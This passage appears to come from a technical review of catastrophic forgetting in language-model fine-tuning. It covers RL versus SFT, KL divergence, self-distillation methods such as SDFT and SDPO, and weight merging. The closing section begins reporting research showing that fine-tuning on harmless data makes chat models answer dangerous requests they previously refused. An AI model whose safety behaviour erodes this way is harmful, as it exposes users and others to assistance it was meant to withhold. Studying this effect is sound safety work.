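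This method keeps the old weights fixed, but the model can still forget because the new blocks, once they produce output, change the inputs to the old blocks after them. A developer can undo the damage by removing the new blocks, but this also removes the new skills. Keeping the blocks makes the model permanently larger. Eight extra blocks in a 32-block model increase the computing for every answer by about a quarter, and adding that many with each update would soon make the model expensive to run.

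Sparse memory fine-tuning, which researchers at Meta proposed, limits changes to a small part of a large table of memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each input, and training updates only those it reads often for the new data but rarely for other text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports a better balance of learning and forgetting on factual questions than full fine-tuning or LoRA. Most existing models have no such table, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models. Full fine-tuning on factual questions sharply lowered their GSM8K scores, while sparse updates caused little forgetting.

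Developers can also train selected layers of an existing model without adding anything. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), researchers at the University of Illinois taught five skills in sequence to models from three families, all of which handle images and text, and tested them on eight other benchmarks. The table shows average changes in points.

| Weights trained | New skills | Other benchmarks |
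|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention projections only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| First two of three feed-forward matrices | +30.5 | −2.1 |

The feed-forward option doesn't train the "down" matrix, which writes each layer's result back into the main signal. This option kept nearly all of the gains in new skills and avoided most of the forgetting. Training only the attention projections protected old abilities slightly better but scored about seven points lower on new skills.

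Some of the forgetting also reversed without any attempt to repair it. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying that after the models learned to count objects, their scores on the other benchmarks dropped sharply, then mostly recovered when the models trained on questions about pathology images, which those benchmarks barely cover. Training on counting had made the models more likely to output numbers in general, and the other scores fell as this tendency grew. The researchers therefore attribute much of the apparent forgetting to a bias in the models' outputs, which training on a different task can remove, rather than to lost knowledge.

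## Training on the model's own outputs: reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model a new task with much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even without constraints on how the weights change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. SFT usually uses answers written by people or other models, while reinforcement learning uses answers generated by the model being trained, an approach called on-policy training. The model already assigns these answers fairly high probability, so learning from them should change its behavior less.

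### Equal skill, different losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions or requests to use software tools. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used math solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, keeping only those with the right final result.

The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, a standard method. The model writes a group of 64 answers to each prompt, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 16 of the 64 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

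They trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, the average score on six older benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after math training. SFT on the chemistry questions produced much the same tradeoff in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of a robot-control model's skill with drawers than SFT did when the model learned to pick up a can.

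Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained the models on following instructions (IFEval), academic questions (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Each cell gives the change in points on the trained task, then the average change on the other tests, which included math problems and two safety benchmarks.

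| Model and method | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
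| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |

SFT produced larger gains than GRPO on IFEval, so that column does not compare models of equal skill. In the Countdown column, GRPO produced much larger gains than SFT and caused no measurable forgetting. SFT on Countdown also damaged ordinary conversation. In a chat benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on it. The SFT model had probably begun to answer everything in the style of a number puzzle.

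The gap is much less clear in the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared, where reasoning training and instruction tuning caused similar losses. However, developers often combine SFT and reinforcement learning, so this comparison may not separate their effects.

### Own answers or wrong answers

Lai and colleagues had attributed the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning to features other than on-policy data. Unlike SFT, GRPO trains the model on answers it writes itself, and it uses the wrong answers as well as the right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

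| Method | Who writes the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model in training | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Other models | No |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, so it amounts to SFT on fresh correct answers from the current model. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Retention therefore depended on where the answers came from rather than on whether training included wrong ones.

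The SimPO result seems to conflict with the CapTrack experiments, in which DPO, another method that trains on preference pairs, caused far less forgetting than SFT. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that DPO measures each answer's probability relative to the starting model and SimPO does not.

Chen and colleagues ruled out two further explanations. The first was the KL penalty, which developers often add to reinforcement learning to keep the model near its starting point. GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. The second was GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. The first table shows that REINFORCE, an older method without this comparison, also caused little forgetting, although models mostly learned less with it than with GRPO.

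### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

average over new prompts of KL(old model ‖ new model)

A developer can compute it during training without any old data.

The researchers found the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in a toy problem, which they used because they could run it hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify clothing images and to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence fit the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and GRPO runs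 fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. Changes in the network's internal activations reached 0.52 to 0.55.

For the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between this KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. In the two smaller models, GRPO always had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But in four of six comparisons between two kinds of SFT on the same model and task, the one with the larger divergence forgot less. They estimated KL from only 100 examples, which adds noise. Still, the measure seems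 better at distinguishing reinforcement learning from SFT than at ranking SFT runs.

### Why learning from filtered answers is a small change

Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. Throwing out the wrong answers and rescaling leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is

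0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 nats

and no distribution that is always correct can be closer. An SFT dataset that happens to contain only the second answer pulls the model toward a distribution ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats away, although the accuracy is the same.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores repeats this filtering at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting one. They note that real neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. The proof measures closeness by KL(new ‖ old), whereas they use KL(old ‖ new) to predict forgetting. In the toy problem, the two measures predicted forgetting about equally well, with R² values of 0.93 and 0.96.

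In the same toy problem, the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own can be calculated for each image. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On this account, forgetting comes from training on answers far from what the model would have written, rather than from SFT itself.

They also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Few weights appeared to change because training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small updates are lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, this effect disappeared and performance was identical.

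### Forward and reverse KL

The direction of the KL divergence matters for another reason. SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ model), where the target is the distribution of training answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the starting model's distribution reweighted toward high-scoring answers.

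Suppose the ideal model needs an old skill A and a new skill C, and almost never produces the nonsense B that lies between them. Compare two imperfect models:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Single-peak model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the spread-out model because it heavily penalizes giving C almost no probability, while reverse KL favors the single peak because it heavily penalizes producing B. In experiments, reinforcement learning preserves the old task better than SFT does. From the KL comparison, one might expect reinforcement learning to settle on one peak, the new task, and abandon the old one, while SFT keeps some probability on both.

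Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which bell curves represent skills. The guess is correct if the model is a single bell curve that has to move from the old peak to the new one. By the time the model covered 90% more of the new peak than before, it had lost 64% of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 70% under reverse KL.

They then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old peak and a smaller one partway to the new peak. Reverse KL moved the smaller curve onto the new peak and left the other almost untouched. Forward KL first stretched the smaller curve and then drew probability away from the curve near the old peak, which reduced the overlap by 12%. A language model has many skills before the update, so the two-curve version is probably the better analogy.

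The simulation exaggerates the effect of KL direction. The forward run that reached the new peak used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse run. At the lower rate, forward KL did not reach the new peak within 1,000 steps. Reverse KL also led to forgetting when the smaller curve started further from the new peak. Reinforcement learning should therefore protect old skills best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

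### How fresh the answers must be

Chen and colleagues found that a model forgot heavily when they sampled answers from it once before training, kept the correct ones and ran ordinary SFT on them. This method should limit forgetting if the closest always-correct distribution is the ideal training target. After this training on MMLU questions, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced the forgetting, in line with Lin and colleagues' advice to use a lower rate for SFT, but the model then fell short on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

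Qwen models trained on new answers generated at the start of each pass matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild forgetting or none. This method also requires less sampling infrastructure than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

Answers sampled once from a model quickly become outdated as it trains on them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers. These gave the model nothing new to learn, yet at any practical learning rate it became worse at following instructions. The likely cause is the sampling noise described earlier for replay. Once this noise has changed the weights even slightly, the answers no longer come from the current model, and further training on them is off-policy.

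### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning gives the model one score per answer, which does not show where the answer went wrong. On-policy distillation keeps the model's own answers but has a second model, the teacher, score every token. The version that Thinking Machines Lab describes works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given to every token.
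3. Each token's score is ln(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. The average of these scores over the student's own tokens is the negative reverse KL divergence. The teacher only scores the student's text, so it needs just one pass over each answer, and training can use unfinished answers. Developers also use the method to combine several specialist teachers in one model.

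The teacher can be an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixing in general chat requests with the original model's answers to limit forgetting. To recover what the model still forgot, the lab then distilled from the original model on the same kind of chat requests, without any documents.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
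|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Instruction-following recovered four of the six points it had lost, and answers about the documents also improved. The original model scored only 18% on those facts, so it could not have taught them, and the repair probably helped the model use what it had already learned. No mix of documents and chat kept the full 85%, and using LoRA for the document training did not prevent the loss.

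This result covers only one model and one repaired ability. The distillation prompts came from a broad instruction dataset, which suits a test of instruction following. A developer who does not know which abilities have declined would have to guess which prompts to use. Thinking Machines Lab also sells access to the training system it used.

### SDFT: a demonstration turns the model into its own teacher

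A teacher from before the update can restore old behavior but knows nothing about the new task. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, obtain a teacher that does by showing the model a worked example. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), needs the same data as SFT, a set of questions with good answers:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
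2. A copy of the model sees the question and the example answer, with an instruction to respond in its own words. It gives its probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's.
4. The copy's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's, so the teacher improves slowly during training.

The method depends on the copy being both good at the task and close to the original model. On a set of software-tool requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% on its own and all of them when given the matching example. With the example, its distribution of answers was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT on the same examples.

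The table shows accuracy on the new task, then the average of six older benchmarks. "Repair" is Thinking Machines Lab's proposed distillation from the original model, applied after SFT.

| Method | Chemistry | Software tools | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
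| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every new task, and its average score on old tasks fell by at most one point. But the instruction-following score, which is part of that average, fell further after the chemistry training, from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each method's settings only by accuracy on the new task, so gentler SFT settings might have reduced forgetting with slightly lower accuracy on that task.

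In a further test, one model learned all three skills in sequence. With SDFT, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with SFT, its accuracy on a skill dropped as soon as training moved on. The chart of these results sets 0 at the original model's accuracy and 1 at the highest accuracy either method reached, so it shows the pattern but not how many percentage points SFT lost.

SDFT can also teach facts, which reinforcement learning does poorly because a model cannot guess a fact it has never seen. In a test using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, the teacher saw both the article and an answer. The student then got 89% of questions about the articles fully right, compared with 80% after SFT and 9% after continued pretraining on the text. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%.

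Theory suggested reverse KL for step 3, but forward KL worked best in practice, so the direction of KL alone cannot explain SDFT's low forgetting. The low forgetting better fits the view that the source of the answers matters most, though the nearby teacher must also contribute.

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and four times as long. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned too little from examples in its prompt to be a useful teacher, and at that size SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry. SDFT beat SFT by four points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with the 14-billion-parameter model. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though only the teacher had been given a text. It was also hard to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, because that requires a large change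 in how the model writes.

### SDPO: good specialists that forget in sequence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Denser ≠ Better* that on-policy answers are not enough to prevent forgetting. They compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method from Hübotter and colleagues that is closely related to SDFT. In SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the model that sees feedback on the student's attempt. GRPO is a stronger baseline than SFT, which the SDFT experiments used.

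When trained on a single subject, SDPO with a fixed teacher raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. SDPO also did well outside the trained subject. The table shows the average for the eight of ten benchmarks outside that subject.

| Trained subject | Before training | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 63.7 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| Science | 62.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
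| Software tools | 61.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| Coding | 64.1 | 64.4 | 67.2 |

SDPO's average score fell below its starting point only after math training, but results on individual benchmarks were less even. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, SDPO lost 1.3 to 4.2 points after each kind of training, while GRPO lost less than one. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each benchmark's text resembled the training data and found the largest losses on benchmarks with medium similarity. They interpret this to mean that training on one subject changes how the model handles related subjects without improving its performance on them, and does not affect distant subjects.

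The serious failures came when one model trained on math, science, software tools and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO's math score fell from 56.4% to 34.4%, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model's scores collapsed to near zero after the third subject. GRPO had learned less than SDPO with a fixed teacher after the math and science stages, but it finished above the original model in every category.

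Wang and colleagues link the collapse to a feedback loop. The teacher scores every token, so an odd pattern in its outputs can affect the student hundreds of times in a single answer. The teacher's weights are then updated from the student's, which reinforces the pattern. GRPO gives the whole answer one score and has no teacher that could drift. They also found that SDPO changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did, which agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that larger shifts in behavior are associated with more forgetting.

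### Holding the teacher still

A fixed teacher avoids the loop but becomes outdated as the student improves. Wang and colleagues propose updating the teacher from the student every ten steps and freezing it in between. If the student stayed fixed, a teacher that moved 5% of the remaining distance toward it at each step would cover about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the original distance in ten steps. They therefore compared this gradual teacher with one that moves 40% of the way in a single jump.

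| Teacher during math training | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| Moves 5% at every step | 34.4 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| Moves 40% every ten steps | 55.0 | 59.0 | 73.5 | 71.8 |
| Fixed | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| Replaced by the student every ten steps | 57.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 72.9 |

The jumps restored most of the learning that the constantly moving teacher had prevented, but they helped old abilities much less. Even the best version scored two points below the original model on GPQA and seven points below it on logic puzzles.

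Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had also seen training become unstable when the current student served as its own teacher, so they used a slow average instead. They tuned the averaging rate for each task and chose values of up to 5%, the rate that failed in the SDPO sequence. The best rate evidently depends on the task, and Wang and colleagues found no single rate that was best for every task. Long answers may be part of the reason. When they also distilled the model's written reasoning, results improved on short tool requests but worsened in math and science, where much of a long solution consists of rechecking and habits of phrasing.

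### Conditions for less forgetting

SDFT outperformed SFT over three skills with a teacher that started close to the model, but SDPO did worse than GRPO over four subjects, as shifts from one stage carried over into the next. These results are compatible if training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting only while the training target stays close to the model and does not drift with it. Nobody has yet run SDFT, SDPO and GRPO on the same sequence of tasks, so the difference could also come from the tasks or the models.

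The model also has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its own answers. If all 64 answers to a problem are wrong, each score equals the group's average and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. A teacher can still give a signal there, but *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* says that the teacher must offer abilities the student did not already meet in training, and that a higher score alone is not enough. When distillation fails, the paper recommends first training the student on answers the teacher wrote, or choosing prompts that suit the teacher. The first remedy is ordinary SFT, so a developer who uses it should test old abilities again before continuing.

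## Averaging and merging weights after fine-tuning

A developer who finds that an update has damaged a model's old abilities can average the updated weights with the original ones. The calculation takes minutes and requires no old data or further training. Each weight becomes

merged weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × new weight

where a is the updated model's share. If training moved a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, setting a to 0.5 puts it at 2.5. Researchers call this linear interpolation. The hope is that the merged model regains most of what it lost and keeps most of what it learned.

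*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) provided early support for averaging weights. It compared many ways to reduce the alignment tax in models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and found averaging particularly effective. Harmon and colleagues write in their literature review that averaging gave the best tradeoff between alignment and old abilities of the techniques tested.

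The 2023 study also proposed using different values of a in different layers. With three groups of layers, for example, a might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 throughout. The method searches for the values that give the highest reward without increasing the overall alignment tax. The researchers report a consistently better tradeoff than a single value gives, including on OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. Both models are small and several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current assistants.

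### Why an average can work

The curvature formula gives one reason to expect averaging to help. Forgetting grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving only a fraction a of the way causes a² times as much forgetting as the full update. The new loss should behave similarly around the updated weights. The merged model is 1 − a of the full distance from those weights, so it should keep 1 − (1 − a)² of the improvement.

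Suppose an update raised the loss on old data by 0.4 nats and lowered the loss on new data by 0.8. Halfway between the original and updated weights, the old loss is up by 0.1 and the new loss is down by 0.6, so the merged model keeps three quarters of the improvement with a quarter of the forgetting.

Stopping the training early might work as well as averaging. If the weights moved in a straight line during fine-tuning, the halfway average of the original and final weights is a point that the run already passed through. The practical advantage of averaging is that a developer can try many values of the mixing weight a after training has finished.

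The calculation assumes that both losses are bowl-shaped along the line between the two models, so that the whole line lies in one low-loss region. If the models have moved far apart, the loss can rise between them. For example, a loss of (w² − 1)² is zero at w = −1 and w = 1, but is 1 at their average, w = 0.

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. Suppose one neuron detects French and another detects code, and a second network has these roles swapped. Averaging the two networks produces a pair of neurons that each respond weakly to both French and code. Copies of one checkpoint are easier to merge because their neurons start in the same order, but long training can still move their weights too far apart to average well.

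### Task vectors and TIES

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a task vector. Interpolation multiplies this vector by a coefficient, a, and adds the result to the old weights. If a developer has trained several specialists from the same checkpoint, task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by its own coefficient and adds them all to the checkpoint's weights.

Specialists may need to change the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a way to handle such conflicts, which works as follows, according to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024):

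1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the original weights.

Here is an example with two specialists and three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
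|---|---|---|---|
| Math specialist's change | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Code specialist's change | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Math, after trimming | +0.6 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Code, after trimming | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Chosen sign | + | none | − |
| TIES result | +0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Plain average | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |

A plain average nearly cancels both changes to the third weight. TIES keeps the code specialist's change in full and discards the math specialist's, so the merged model may lose some of the math skill.

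TIES is less useful when a developer merges a model with an earlier version of itself, because a single task vector has no sign conflicts. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) used TIES in this way to recover language reasoning that models had lost when they learned to handle images. The method started from the image-capable model and moved it toward the language model, so only the trimming and adding steps of TIES applied. Trimming discarded the small differences between the two models, so the weights that differed least kept their updated values.

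### Three attempts to undo an update

Harmon and colleagues tested whether merging could reverse the forgetting they had measured in released models. They merged three models, each with seven billion weights, with the checkpoints they came from: Qwen2.5-Coder with the Qwen2.5 base model, and the reasoning models OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 with Qwen2.5-Instruct. The original checkpoint contributed 20% or 80% of each merged model.

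The table gives MMLU scores for models along the path from the original model to the updated one. Each score is an estimate of the percentage of questions the model can answer, corrected for lucky guesses.

| Updated model and subject | Original | 80% original | 20% original | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker, liberal arts | 73.0 | 73.3 | 66.6 | 59.2 |
| OpenThinker, mathematics | 65.3 | 70.1 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
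| OpenThinker, average of six categories | 66.1 | 67.3 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| OpenThinker3, mathematics | 65.3 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 81.1 |

For OpenThinker, the mix with 80% original weights recovered all of the update's losses in liberal arts and kept about 70% of its gain in mathematics. The mix's average is 1.2 points above the original model's, too little to count as a real improvement. Even so, 3.6% of all questions went from right to wrong relative to the original, after the chance correction. The mix with 20% original weights did worse in mathematics than either model it combined, so even for OpenThinker, performance did not change steadily between the two models.

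For OpenThinker3, both mixes were far worse than either parent. They often repeated words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer. One would expect this if the two models lie in separate low-loss regions with a high barrier between them.

The coding merge also failed, though less badly. In one comparison, the reference model scored 58.0% and the linear merges scored 56.0% and 53.9%. Harmon and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation (SLERP), which moves the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, and those merges scored 49.9% and 46.1%. The arc and the line nearly coincide when two models are close, so the gap between the SLERP and linear scores suggests that these two models were far apart or that the merges differed in some other way.

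It is unclear which models were merged for coding. In seven of eight categories, the reference scores match the ones Harmon and colleagues report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version, not the ones for the Qwen2.5 base model and Qwen2.5-Coder.

They conclude that merging "does not reliably mitigate forgetting", which fairly summarizes one modest success and two failures. The tests do not rule out better results with other shares or with shares that vary by layer.

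Harmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures. The first is that they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more. This can't be the main reason, because the alignment-tax study also averaged just two, the models before and after reinforcement learning. The second is that training had moved these models' weights unusually far, which fits the OpenThinker3 results better. Reinforcement learning often changes a model less than SFT does, and if that was true in the alignment-tax study, it would also explain why averaging worked there. Nobody has tested this directly by measuring the distance between many pairs of checkpoints and then merging them.

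A developer can also keep several checkpoints without merging their weights. Harmon and colleagues describe work by Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models in training can no longer solve some problems that earlier checkpoints could. Li and colleagues therefore sample answers from recent checkpoints in turn. This avoids the risk that averaging the weights produces a bad model, but the developer has to store and run several models and choose among their answers.

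### Merging specialists instead

Developers also merge weights to combine skills from separate training runs, and this can cause forgetting too. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with methods that require training. The researchers used four models from the Qwen and Ministral families, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They trained specialists from each model by reinforcement learning and combined them in two sets of three. One set covered mathematics, instruction-following and database queries. The other covered database queries, household tasks in a text-based simulation and online shopping.

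The table averages results over all eight combinations of model and set. "Gains recovered" compares the combined model's improvement on the trained skills with that of the best specialist on each benchmark. The last column gives the average change, in points, on benchmarks outside those skills.

| Method | Gains recovered | Change outside trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all skills together by reinforcement learning | 98.6% | −1.1 |
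| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 97.4% | −2.5 |
| Merging | 92.3% | −2.7 |
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 97.0% | −3.6 |

Two other forms of distillation lost 3.3 and 4.0 points outside the trained skills. Merging preserved old abilities about as well as on-policy distillation and better than SFT, but recovered less of the new skills. Joint reinforcement learning did best on both measures. But with joint training, changing how one skill is trained may mean retuning the whole run, while a developer with separate specialists can retrain one and merge again.

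Merging worked better in larger models and with skills that overlapped less. It recovered 99.0% of the gains in Qwen3-8B but only 87.3% in Qwen3-1.7B. Across the four models, it recovered 96.6% in the more varied set and 87.9% in the set of three interactive tasks, whose specialists probably made conflicting changes to more of the same weights.

Some losses were also much larger than the 2.7-point average. After Xie and colleagues merged the interactive specialists of Qwen3.5-4B, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 68.1% to 46.5%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, hardly changed. SFT on the specialists' answers lowered the AIME score to 48.7%, but joint reinforcement learning left it at 67.4%.

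### Choosing the coefficients

Xie and colleagues tried eleven merging methods and picked the best configuration for each model and set, which was task arithmetic in seven of the eight cases and TIES in the other. Simple averaging, which gives each of three specialists a coefficient of one third, recovered only about half of the gains in Qwen3-8B. It dilutes every specialist's changes, even to weights that the others did not change.

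Larger coefficients avoid this dilution but can push the model out of the low-loss region. In the varied set, Qwen3-8B recovered 82.9% of the mathematics gain with a coefficient of 1.3 for the math specialist. When that coefficient was raised to 1.6 and the other two stayed at 0.7, the merged model's mathematics score fell to about 36 points below the starting model's. TIES with the same coefficients recovered 92.4% of the gain. TIES averages agreeing changes, whereas task arithmetic adds them, so the weights probably moved less.

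Varying the coefficients by layer, as the alignment-tax study had proposed, raised average recovery from 91.5% to 100.8% in validation tests for the interactive specialists of Qwen3-1.7B. But it lowered recovery from 122.0% to 105.5% for the varied specialists of Qwen3.5-4B.

Computing a merge takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but each candidate needs testing on GPUs, and Xie and colleagues tried up to 64 configurations for one model and set. They kept the configuration whose weakest trained skill scored highest. They did not consider old abilities outside those skills when choosing, so smaller coefficients might have preserved more of them. They merged only separate specialists, so their experiments do not show whether averaging a damaged model with its earlier version would repair it.

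### Averaging in released models

Developers of major open models use weight averaging mostly for purposes other than reversing an update. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged checkpoints from the last phase of a single pretraining run, as the learning rate fell to zero. In post-training, it also averaged models trained at the same stage with different data or settings. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes a similar average of models trained with different settings. These models are similar and were trained for the same purpose, so averaging them mainly smooths out differences between runs and does not restore the weights from before the update.

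Gemma 3 comes closer to averaging a model with an earlier version of itself. Google's 2025 report lists an improved version of WARP among the model's reinforcement learning methods. The original WARP merges several copies trained by reinforcement learning, then moves the result part of the way back to the starting checkpoint to recover what the model learned in pretraining. The report does not give separate results for that step, so readers can't tell how much of the model's earlier ability it restored.

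Different specialist models have also been merged outside the laboratory. Harmon and colleagues cite Pipatanakul and colleagues (2025), who merged a model fine-tuned for a particular language with a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model to add reasoning without losing the language skills. Both models were based on the same 70-billion-weight Llama model. Xie and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 chose on-policy distillation to combine specialists. In Xie and colleagues' own tests on Qwen3-8B, however, merging recovered about as much of the specialists' gains as on-policy distillation did.

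## How much safety behavior survives ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained both models for one pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images.

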